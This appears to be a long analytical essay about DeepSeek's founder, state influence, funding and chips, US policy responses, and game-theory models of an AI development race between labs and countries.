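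Liang's argument about chips was mostly technical. Nvidia's advantage rests partly on CUDA, the software programmers use to write code for its chips. Code written for CUDA does not run on a Huawei chip, so a customer who switches must rewrite it. Liang told investors that AI could now do much of that rewriting, and that DeepSeek was helping develop TileLang, a higher-level language that makes it easier to move code between chips. He said production capacity was the only serious problem left, and predicted that within a year people would stop thinking of Chinese chips as hard to use.

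Liang was less optimistic about the models. HK01's *DeepSeek不做｢更賺錢｣的公司* reports that he put China 12 to 18 months behind the United States and said it had used a twentieth of the computing. A month earlier, DeepSeek's report on V4 had estimated a gap of three to six months. The estimates may measure different things, since the V4 report compared published models, while Liang may have been counting what American labs had not yet released. He was also explaining to investors why DeepSeek needed money for chips, so a larger gap helped his case.

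Liang attributed the whole gap to resources and said the people were about equally good. In his view, China's lasting advantages were cost and product design. According to ChinaTalk, he expected American labs to stay ahead in ability while China produced tokens for the whole world, as it had come to produce many other goods, and pushed the price down. That is a national ambition, but it does not require China to reach AGI first.

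### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Liang told Waves that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas. The world's top 50 experts might not be in China, he said, but "perhaps we can train such talents ourselves".

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, tested this idea in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025). They traced where 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers had studied and worked, and found usable records for 201.

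| Career history | Researchers | Share of the 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Only Chinese institutions | 111 | 55% |
| At least one American institution | 49 | 24% |
| Neither of these | 41 | 20% |

Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now train excellent AI researchers without foreign help, and that the United States can no longer assume the best ones will come and stay.

The study supports a weaker version of Liang's claim than the one he made about V2. Most of DeepSeek's researchers trained entirely in China, but about a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and what they brought back may have mattered out of proportion to their number. The counts cannot show why anyone joined. DeepSeek prefers new graduates and doctoral students, who have had little time to work abroad. A lab with no interest in national pride could end up with a similar staff by hiring young people in Hangzhou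 and Beijing.

### Official attention and travel limits in early 2025

Premier Li Qiang, China's head of government, invited Liang to a meeting on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Guests were invited to comment on a draft of the government's annual policy report. The Reuters profile reprinted by Fidelity describes television footage of a youthful Liang among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned companies. Hardly anyone outside the field had heard of R1 yet, so officials must have chosen him because of DeepSeek's earlier models. The premier holds such meetings every year to hear opinions, and there is no public sign that Liang received instructions at this one.

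On 17 February Liang attended a larger meeting at which Xi Jinping, China's leader, addressed the heads of leading private companies. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, also attended. Liang was not among the six business leaders whom Xinhua, the state news agency, named as speakers. Beijing had spent several years tightening its control over private technology companies, and Xi used the meeting to signal that they were back in favour. Liang's presence helped him do so because DeepSeek was by then the most admired of them abroad.

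Controls on DeepSeek's people followed. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, reportedly because officials feared that they might reveal confidential information or that a foreign government might detain them. In March The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer was holding some of their passports. It also reported that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were vetting potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders.

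These reports relied on unnamed sources. If they are accurate, Liang's refusal of outside investors that spring may not have been entirely his own choice. The travel limits would also conflict with the wishes of researchers who publish their methods for recognition, since they would normally want to receive it at conferences. But the limits may also have suited the company, which was worried about losing staff, so they do not prove that the state was acting against Liang's wishes.

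### Pressure to use Huawei chips

The state's wishes have most clearly affected DeepSeek's research through the choice of chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, after R1's success, to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on them, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. According to the newspaper, these problems were a main reason DeepSeek missed a release planned for May.

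If that account is right, the state had enough influence to make DeepSeek try an unsuitable chip and lose months, but it could not, or chose not to, make the company persist with it. The episode also shows Liang's own priorities, since DeepSeek put building a better model ahead of national self-sufficiency when the two conflicted.

Beijing also influences which foreign chips companies may buy. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the government had given DeepSeek conditional approval to buy Nvidia's H200, a chip that Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia sell in China.

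In the transcript, Liang described DeepSeek's relationship with Huawei as friendly. He said Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than larger internet companies received. According to ChinaTalk, he said those companies needed the chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He also said DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a domestic hardware industry.

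That remark is the clearest sign that Liang would spend money for a national purpose, though DeepSeek would also benefit from having a second supplier. "Noncompliant" most naturally means chips that American rules bar from China, which would make the remark close to an admission, but it could also refer to Beijing's own guidance against buying Nvidia products. The transcript is unconfirmed and machine-made, so one adjective in it cannot settle the matter.

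According to HK01, Liang also told investors that DeepSeek's total computing power was equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate that the company's H100s and H800s alone already came to about that amount in early 2025. Either the estimate was too high or Liang left something out. He had some reason to leave chips out if part of the stock was illegal to export, and the host of the meeting was already worried about chip numbers leaking.

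### State money in 2026

Liang had earlier been wary of investors linked to the government, but in 2026 he accepted one and gave it better terms than any other investor. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which Beijing set up in early 2025, put about $150 million into the June round, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story.

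Other outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages. The fund bought shares in DeepSeek directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* (2026). It was also exempt from the five-year ban on selling, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which relied on a Reuters story whose claims Reuters could not independently verify.

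The special terms look more important than the stake. The fund's 1 billion yuan bought about a quarter of one percent of DeepSeek, too little to outvote anyone. The Journal's sources also said that the fund had once planned to lead the round. Liang led it himself, so either he kept the state's share down or the fund lost interest in a larger one.

A small state stake can bring power if it comes with other rights. In 2021 a company linked to the government bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. None of the reports of DeepSeek's June round mentions a board seat for the national fund.

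State investors put in far more in the second round. The figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, which is based on details of the round that the publication obtained. East Money's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relayed The Information's breakdown in Chinese. The amounts of state money in the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Round | Total raised | State money | State share |
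|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Just over 50bn yuan | About 1bn yuan | 2% |
| October 2026 | 105.5bn yuan | About 28bn yuan | 27% |
| Both rounds | About 156bn yuan | About 30bn yuan | 19% |

The percentages are consistent with the other known figures. The national fund's 1 billion yuan is 2% of the June round, and the two rounds combined give 19%. The June total includes 20 billion yuan from Liang himself, which makes the jump look a little larger than it was. Among outside investors, the state's share rose from about 3% to 27%.

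The national fund added only 1 billion yuan in October. The rest came from state-owned companies, which East Money lists as China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities, each investing between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) confirms China Mobile and China Telecom from company registration records, which list them as partners in Hangzhou Chengyan.

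Liang controls Chengyan's votes, so China Mobile and China Telecom have bought a share of the profits without a say in the company. At the October price, the state's investments from both rounds are together worth just under 5% of DeepSeek. Only the national fund's part, less than half a percent, is known to carry votes.

Ordinary business reasons could explain much of the new money. The telephone companies sell cloud services, and CITIC Securities is preparing DeepSeek's stock listing. The Information's sources said DeepSeek doubled the round because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive and because it feared an AI bubble. To raise twice as much in a hurry, DeepSeek would naturally turn to large state-owned companies, which have a lot of cash. But the Communist Party appoints the top managers of companies such as China Mobile, so officials could also easily have encouraged them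 to invest.

### The Inner Mongolia cluster

The largest sign of DeepSeek's alignment with Beijing is its reported plan to build a cluster of 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, a northern region with cheap electricity. The cluster would have ten times as many chips as Liang said Huawei had allocated to DeepSeek by May.

Liang estimates that four Ascend 950s do the work of one Nvidia GB300, according to HK01. If the new cluster used only 950s, it would match roughly 40,000 GB300s, four-fifths of the 50,000 he thought DeepSeek would need to train a model as large as the leading American ones. In May he did not think DeepSeek could afford such a run, but it has since raised another 105.5 billion yuan.

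The comparison assumes that a large Huawei cluster would lose no more speed to communication between chips than an Nvidia one. That is uncertain, because connecting four times as many chips makes exchanging data harder, and DeepSeek's earlier attempt to train on Huawei chips reportedly failed. Huawei must also produce the chips, and Liang called production the bottleneck.

If DeepSeek builds the cluster and trains its main models there, it will have done what officials reportedly asked of it in 2025. That would not prove it was obeying them, because a lab that cannot reliably buy Nvidia's best chips, and sees their price rising, would have a strong commercial reason to order Huawei's.

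### How much the state directs DeepSeek

The timeline weakens the case for state direction. High-Flyer paid for the work up to R1, no state investor is known to have owned part of DeepSeek before June 2026, and every reported instance of official pressure came after R1 was finished. The state therefore did not cause the work that made DeepSeek famous, though it may have shaped much of what came later.

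In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent" to explain why DeepSeek has to make money. ChinaTalk doubts the remark should be taken literally, because the Communist Party has so much more power than a small lab, and thinks Liang was reassuring investors that he would manage money carefully. Within weeks the national fund had invested 1 billion yuan. Liang may still have been right about subsidies, since an investment is not a gift, but his remark doesn't show how much control the state has.

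Officials can influence DeepSeek without funding it. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot avoids subjects such as Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings or repeats the official line on them. The government also influences which chips DeepSeek can import, whether its researchers can travel and when its shares can begin trading. A company in that position might follow official wishes without being ordered to.

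The evidence of state influence on DeepSeek is strongest for chips, travel and political content. There is little sign that officials set the lab's research agenda or pace, and the one reported intervention in training slowed it down. No report shows officials ordering DeepSeek to publish its models or to stop publishing them. It released V4.1-Flash and its October update under an open licence after the national fund became a shareholder, so Beijing is either content with open releases or has not yet tried to end them.

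Beijing's attitude may be changing. HK01's *梁文鋒揚言不希望DeepSeek成下一間騰訊式企業 冀能實現AGI* relays a Bloomberg report that the government has started to treat DeepSeek and other leading labs as national assets to nurture, protect and eventually turn into exports, as it once did with steelworks and shipyards. This is close to Liang's picture of China as the world's cheapest producer of AI. Open releases fit the export goal badly in one respect, since a country earns nothing directly when foreigners download a model and run it themselves.

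### How Washington read DeepSeek

American investors and politicians began to describe DeepSeek as a national challenger within days of R1's release. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January 2025. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957 frightened the United States into creating NASA and spending heavily on science education.

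The Sputnik comparison fits the shock R1 caused, but the two events have little else in common. The Soviet government built Sputnik in secret as part of a military rocket programme, while a hedge fund paid for R1, and DeepSeek published the method and the weights. Two days before making the comparison, Andreessen had praised the model as a gift to the world.

President Trump's first response treated DeepSeek as a competitor to learn from. He told Republican members of Congress on 27 January that R1 should be "a wake-up call for our industries". He also said that a cheaper way of building AI would be good for the United States, since American companies could spend less and get the same result.

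The House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party took a much harsher view in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published in April 2025. The committee called DeepSeek a profound threat to national security and made four main accusations:

- It sent Americans' data to China through systems connected to China Mobile.
- It altered or suppressed its answers on topics such as democracy, Taiwan and human rights, which the committee said happened in 85% of cases.
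- It had probably copied American models by distillation.
- It ran on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, some of which may have reached it in breach of export rules.

Some of these accusations are better supported than others. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, where the law requires companies to help the intelligence services, and anyone could test the chatbot's political answers. But both practices follow from rules that apply to every Chinese AI service, so they are weak evidence of DeepSeek's own motives. The claims about distillation and chips rested mainly on statements by American companies and on outside estimates.

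American officials later made stronger accusations without publishing their evidence. In June 2025 one told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get banned chips. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 another official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed into China, and that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. Liang's reported remark about noncompliant chips makes that accusation more believable, but it includes neither the type of chip nor the number.

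### Bans, chip rules and the blacklist

Governments quickly restricted the app. Texas banned it from state-owned devices on 31 January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. The US Navy and NASA told their staff not to use it. Australia, Taiwan and several South Korean ministries adopted similar bans, and Italy's data protection authority blocked the app over its handling of personal information.

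These measures cover data sent to DeepSeek's servers but have little effect on the open weights, which Microsoft and Amazon were offering to their own cloud customers in the same weeks. A closed Chinese model would have been much easier to keep out.

Export controls affect DeepSeek more, and Washington has changed them several times:

| Date | Change in American chip rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans sales of the A100 and H100 to China |
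| October 2023 | Extends the ban to the H800, which DeepSeek used for V3 and R1 |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the weaker H20 |
| August 2025 | Allows H20 sales again in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% |

The April 2025 restriction is the only one that could have been a response to R1, and the Trump administration reversed it within months. Nvidia and some officials argued that Chinese developers should keep depending on American chips. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had permission to offer China a much better chip than the H20 it could sell when R1 came out, so the record does not show the government steadily tightening restrictions on a rival it feared.

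Washington has also held back from its most direct measure against DeepSeek, adding it to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, the Entity List. American companies need a licence to sell most technology to anyone on the list. Officials have considered adding DeepSeek but have held off, probably in part because it would disturb trade negotiations with Beijing. A listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to buy American chips and equipment legally. It would not stop Americans from downloading the models, and it would give DeepSeek another reason to build on Huawei chips.

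### A national role that Liang did not choose

The order of events fits the idea that others imposed a national race on DeepSeek better than the idea that the state directed the lab from the start. Until January 2025, DeepSeek was a privately funded lab with a patriotic founder. Then American commentators compared it to Sputnik, Chinese leaders invited its founder to Beijing, and both governments took more interest in what it could buy and whom it could deal with. Export controls had already made chips scarce, and official encouragement to use Huawei chips made DeepSeek's choice of hardware a question of national loyalty.

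Liang seems to have tried to limit this. He stayed out of public view and denied votes to every state investor except the national fund. ChinaTalk judges that he does not want DeepSeek to be openly part of a state project, but accepts that dependence on Chinese suppliers is coming and sees value in agreeing with Beijing about technological independence.

Some of his decisions have nevertheless made the national explanation more convincing. The House committee's 2025 complaint about China Mobile concerned code and network connections. Since October 2026 China Mobile has also been an investor in DeepSeek. The shares it holds carry no votes, but that is unlikely to reassure foreign officials deciding whether to trust DeepSeek.

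## The coordination-trap explanation: racing because others race

A lab that cares little about what it could win may still race because it expects its rivals to push ahead and fears falling behind. Labs are in a coordination trap when each does better by racing as long as the others race, but all would be better off if none did. They stay in it because they have no reliable way to agree to stop and to check that the others have stopped.

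### Multipolar traps

The blogger Scott Alexander described the general pattern in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) and called it a multipolar trap. People compete for one thing, such as profit, and some of them find that they can get more of it by sacrificing something else, such as clean water. Those who refuse to do the same fall behind or fail. Eventually everyone has made the sacrifice, so nobody is ahead any longer, and the clean water is gone. Alexander's examples include fish farms that pollute a shared lake and arms races between countries.

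Some readers thought Moloch stood for capitalism. Alexander agreed that capitalism was a big part of what he meant, but said it did not quite fit. Marx's argument applies to firms that must expand to survive, but a multipolar trap can also catch governments, or scientists competing for credit.

In Alexander's version, nobody has to be afraid or plan ahead, because competition removes whoever refuses the sacrifice. High-Flyer's money protected DeepSeek from that for three years, so the lab could survive while neglecting its app and charging less than customers would have paid. Alexander counted spare resources among the things that hold these traps back. DeepSeek had less protection by 2026, when richer rivals could hire its researchers away.

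Labs can also fall into a trap by speeding up when they foresee a rival's advance, before they have lost anything. Game theorists have studied this kind of trap.

### The race model of 2013

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave the first well-known mathematical model of an AI race. They worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and they assumed that the first team to build a true AI would gain enormously. The model has four main parts:

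- **Ability:** each of *n* teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- **Safety:** each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- **Winning:** a team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.
- **Enmity:** a team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins. At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

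Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own. Suppose all the teams choose the same safety level, and one of them cuts its level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races it now runs an extra risk of ε. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

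*s* × *e* ÷ μ = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

The table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster, using their formulas with μ = 2. At that value, the largest possible difference in ability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any ability | Each knows only its own | All abilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
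| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility and extra teams predictably make the race more dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information does too. When abilities are public, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows, because the second-place team would otherwise overtake it by cutting corners. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a team ahead by 0.2 takes a fifth of the possible precautions, and one ahead by 0.8 takes four-fifths.

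Adding teams can make the race slightly safer, however, if teams know only their own abilities and ability matters a great deal. With more teams, the winner is more likely to be a very able one that has no need to take risks.

The model has a single race, which ends when the first AI is built. That may fit a race to AGI, but it poorly describes the race to release the next chatbot. Liang told investors that he expected a first mover's advantage to be brief, and if he is right, a lab that loses one round is not much worse off.

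### Two labs and one prize

In a smaller example of the trap, with invented numbers, two equally able labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. A fast lab beats a careful one 80% of the time. Going fast can also cause a disaster, in which each lab loses an amount D no matter who caused it. The chance of disaster is zero if both are careful, 20% if one is fast and 40% if both are.

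expected payoff = chance of winning × 100 − chance of disaster × D

If the other lab is careful, a lab gets 80 − 0.2D by going fast and 50 by being careful. If the other lab goes fast, a lab gets 50 − 0.4D by going fast and 20 − 0.2D by being careful. In both cases, going fast is better when D is below 150. But if both labs go fast, each gets 50 − 0.4D. When D is above zero, that is less than the 50 each would get if both were careful.

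| D | Both careful | One fast | Both fast | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 each | Fast lab 80, careful lab 20 | 50 each | Fast |
| 50 | 50 each | Fast lab 70, careful lab 10 | 30 each | Fast |
| 100 | 50 each | Fast lab 60, careful lab 0 | 10 each | Fast |
| 140 | 50 each | Fast lab 52, careful lab −8 | −6 each | Fast |
| 200 | 50 each | Fast lab 40, careful lab −20 | −30 each | Careful |

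At D = 100, each lab knows it would get 50 if both were careful. But a lab that expects its rival to be careful can get 60 by going fast, and a lab that expects its rival to go fast gets 10 by going fast too and nothing by being careful. So both go fast and get 10 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At D = 140, both labs expect to lose by competing, but either would expect to do even worse by slowing down alone. The trap disappears only when disaster looks so bad that being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does.

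The prize of 100 can stand for profit, credit for a discovery or national standing. The labs can want different things, as long as only one of them can get what it wants. The incentive to race depends on how much worse it is to lose than to win. A purely curious lab would be just as happy to read a rival's answer, so it gets 100 whoever wins and has no reason to go fast if there is any danger.

A blogger argued in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* that Alexander was too pessimistic because he seemed to assume people are completely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would be enough to change the outcome. The example partly supports this. At D = 100, going fast raises a lab's payoff by 10 and lowers its rival's by 50, so a lab stays careful if it gives its rival's payoff more than a fifth of the weight it gives its own. A weight of 5% is enough only if D is above about 136. Slight goodwill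 can therefore end a race when going fast barely benefits a lab, but not when the labs see a large prize and little danger.

### What this implies for DeepSeek

Suppose one of the labs is DeepSeek, and Liang puts D at zero while an American rival puts it at 100. By Liang's estimate, DeepSeek gets 50 whether both labs are careful or both are fast. It gains 30 by going fast whatever the rival does, and because it loses nothing when both race, it is not in a trap.

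The rival can work this out, so it knows it will get 10 if it races and nothing if it doesn't. It races, though it would have had 50 if both had been careful. DeepSeek has trapped the rival without feeling any pressure itself. If disaster is a real possibility, DeepSeek faces it too but has left it out of its calculation.

A lab in DeepSeek's position would have no reason to oppose a joint slowdown or to ask for one, because it expects 50 whether both labs race or both slow down. If its rival slowed down first, it would gain by continuing, so any agreement would need a way to check that DeepSeek was keeping to it. The example assumes only that Liang gives the danger much less weight than his rivals do, and it doesn't show how seriously he takes it.

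Even a lab that sees no danger can be in a milder trap, because racing costs money. If D is zero and going fast costs each lab 20 in extra chips and salaries, a lab still does better by going fast. It gets 60 instead of 50 against a careful rival, and 30 instead of 20 against a fast one. But if both go fast, each gets 30 instead of the 50 each would get if both were careful. This milder trap fits DeepSeek's position in 2026 better than a shared fear of catastrophe does, since the company was raising money largely to keep its staff and buy chips.

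The labs in the example are equally able, but DeepSeek has usually been behind the American leaders. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, between a leading state and a trailing one. Each state can pause or race, and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. They found four possible outcomes, depending mostly on how costly the states think a catastrophe would be:

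- Both pause, because the danger outweighs anything they could win.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other.
- The leader pauses and the trailing state races, because it sees a small chance to overtake and doesn't think a catastrophe would be so bad.

DeepSeek resembles the trailing state in the last case, except that a company answers to a government that could stop it. Roussel and colleagues also found that a pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage. DeepSeek's open releases may reduce that advantage, since anyone who loses a race to DeepSeek can download the winning model.

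In the Oxford model, open releases also do harm. They let more teams compete, as Moonshot did with a design based on V3, and they give everyone better information about who is close behind. But Armstrong and colleagues suggested sharing discoveries as a way to reduce enmity. Openness probably makes a race less hostile but more crowded, and the model cannot show which effect is larger.

### DeepSeek as a reason to keep pace

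After R1, some American lab leaders cited DeepSeek as a reason to stay ahead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* on 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell. He thought investors had misread what cheaper training means. He guessed that labs' improvements cut the cost of training a model of a given quality about fourfold a year, but he argued that smarter models are so valuable that labs spend the savings on training better ones.

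Amodei thought V3 fit this trend. He reasoned that a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should have cost three or four times less by then. He estimated that V3 was also about a factor of two weaker, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. He expected American and Chinese labs to apply DeepSeek's methods to training runs costing billions of dollars. If he was right, every lab speeds up when one lab publishes an efficient method.

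Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it could not, the United States and its allies would lead, at least for a time. He concluded that R1 had made export controls "even more existentially important".

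Amodei was not arguing that American labs should be careless. The Oxford model even provides a safety argument for export controls, since a leader with a wider margin can take more precautions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made that case in 2024, writing that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. But this works only if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead. In his essay, Amodei raised the possibility of using AI to build better AI until a temporary lead became durable, and a country that did that would be extending its lead instead of giving some of it up for safety.

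Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day, took the opposing view that the controls might be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations, arguing that the company did not have much less computing power than American labs. He guessed that the major ones had at most two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek. The V3 report partly contradicts him, since DeepSeek's engineers wrote software specifically to get round the H800's slow links. That does not prove that the controls backfired, because the same engineers might have achieved more with better chips.

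Amodei said that he did not see DeepSeek as an adversary. He described its staff as "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology", and said the danger came from the authoritarian government they answer to. His case for staying ahead would therefore hold even if the prestige explanation were entirely correct, because in a coordination trap a rival's good intentions offer little reassurance if someone else may control what it builds.

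OpenAI (2025) cited DeepSeek in a submission to the White House on 13 March, when the Trump administration was preparing its AI Action Plan. It wrote that R1's abilities were at best on a par with several American models, and that R1 was more noteworthy as "a gauge of the state of this competition". It said DeepSeek showed that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". This is close to what the Oxford model predicts about information, since OpenAI learned from R1 how near a rival was and treated the news as a reason to move faster.

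OpenAI then connected DeepSeek to several requests:

- It asked for relief from state AI laws, since legislators had proposed 781 AI bills that year and Chinese firms would find it easier to ignore them.
- It asked the government to protect its right to train on copyrighted work. If Chinese developers could use any data and American ones could not, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".
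- It asked for government help with financing and faster permits for data centres and power lines.

OpenAI had reason to want all of these even without DeepSeek, and it acknowledged that most of the proposals came from an Economic Blueprint it had already published. It also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". High-Flyer had paid for the lab, and no public evidence supported the claim of subsidy. Reported limits on staff travel gave some support to the claim of control, but the claim went further than the evidence. None of the proposals involved an agreement with China to slow down.

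The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* reported that Anthropic had also raised concerns about R1 in its submission. Both companies compete with DeepSeek, so their warnings served their interests. That isn't a reason to think they were insincere, because a lab caught in a coordination trap would say the same things as a lab looking for an excuse to race.

### Critics who call the race a choice

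A month before R1 came out, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, attacked the case for racing from within. People who want the United States to race to ASI assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accepted both assumptions and drew the opposite conclusion:

- A rival government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it was finished.
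- An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and hurrying would make that more likely.
- The few people in charge of such an AI would have so much power at home that democracy might not survive a victory.

They argued that countries therefore face a trust dilemma, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* from holding back and *p* + 1 from racing, so holding back is better if *p* is above one in nine. On this view, inspections do not have to be perfect, because each side has little to gain from cheating.

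The two-lab example also becomes a trust dilemma if the first lab to go fast causes most of the danger. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30% when one lab is fast and 40% when both are, and D is 200. A lab facing a careful rival gets 50 by being careful and 20 by going fast. A lab facing a fast rival gets −40 by being careful and −30 by going fast. Each lab does best by copying what it expects the other to do, and should be careful if it thinks the chance that the other will be careful is above 25%. At D = 120, that chance would have to be above 75%. Whether labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma therefore depends partly on how much danger a second racer adds, which nobody has measured.

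Katzke and Futerman's own paper contains an argument that racing is unavoidable. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of an ASI it builds. It also thinks that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It will therefore build the ASI. Katzke and Futerman reply that this treats China's choice as fixed, when China would also prefer that nobody built one. Their reply works only if China sees the danger in the same way, and a government or lab that thinks the risk of losing control is near zero does not.

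The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made a related objection to a proposed ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues report that it pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to build superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and warned that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage. The sum matches the 380 billion yuan that Alibaba had already promised to spend on cloud computing and AI infrastructure, so much of it was probably ordinary business spending. The objection still holds against a one-sided pause, but not against the joint pause that Roussel and colleagues defend. They concede that the conditions for a joint pause look limited at present, but think rising public concern is improving them. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for the ban, and their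 paper has not been peer reviewed.

A joint pause would be hard to verify, and DeepSeek has made it harder. Katzke and Futerman expect an ASI project to need enormous data centres that satellites could spot, but they admit that monitoring would be harder if better methods reduced the scale needed. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, few enough to fit in an ordinary data centre. But frontier models are being trained on larger and larger clusters, and one with the 50,000 chips that Liang thought he needed would be hard to hide.

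### Critics who call the race a story

Other critics, including Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), doubt that China is racing at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not appear to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public, and that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a race had been constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". The paper notes that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. It also takes Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China as a sign that the American government has not been racing consistently.

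DeepSeek publishes its weights and methods, which supports part of this. But it announced its aim of building AGI in 2023, long before American politicians had heard of it, and Alibaba has since announced a similar aim. The ambitions of Chinese labs are real, even if American commentators may have exaggerated the Chinese government's part in the race.

Believing that rivals are racing can also cause a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, labs do better by racing whatever they believe about each other, but in a trust dilemma those beliefs decide the outcome. If American officials become convinced that China is racing, their best response is to race, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may then feel compelled to do the same. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, and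 who compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red". In the Oxford model, it corresponds to an enmity close to 1.

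## Whether DeepSeek is racing, and whether it would slow if others did

American officials and lab leaders have often assumed that DeepSeek is racing them. It has the same goal as OpenAI and Anthropic, and its models come close to theirs. But a lab could pursue that goal and build such models for reasons unrelated to its rivals, so Liang's comments about time and rivals, and the timing of DeepSeek's work, are more useful evidence.

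### A goal that depends on rivals

One goal that Liang gave investors in May 2026 was set relative to American labs. He wanted to cut the gap between Chinese and American AI to six months, or three, with a fraction of the computing power, according to 凤凰网, which published 52 of his remarks and warned that some wording might differ from the original. He also said that companies would end up differing mainly in cost and then in timing, because being a few months earlier or later matters.

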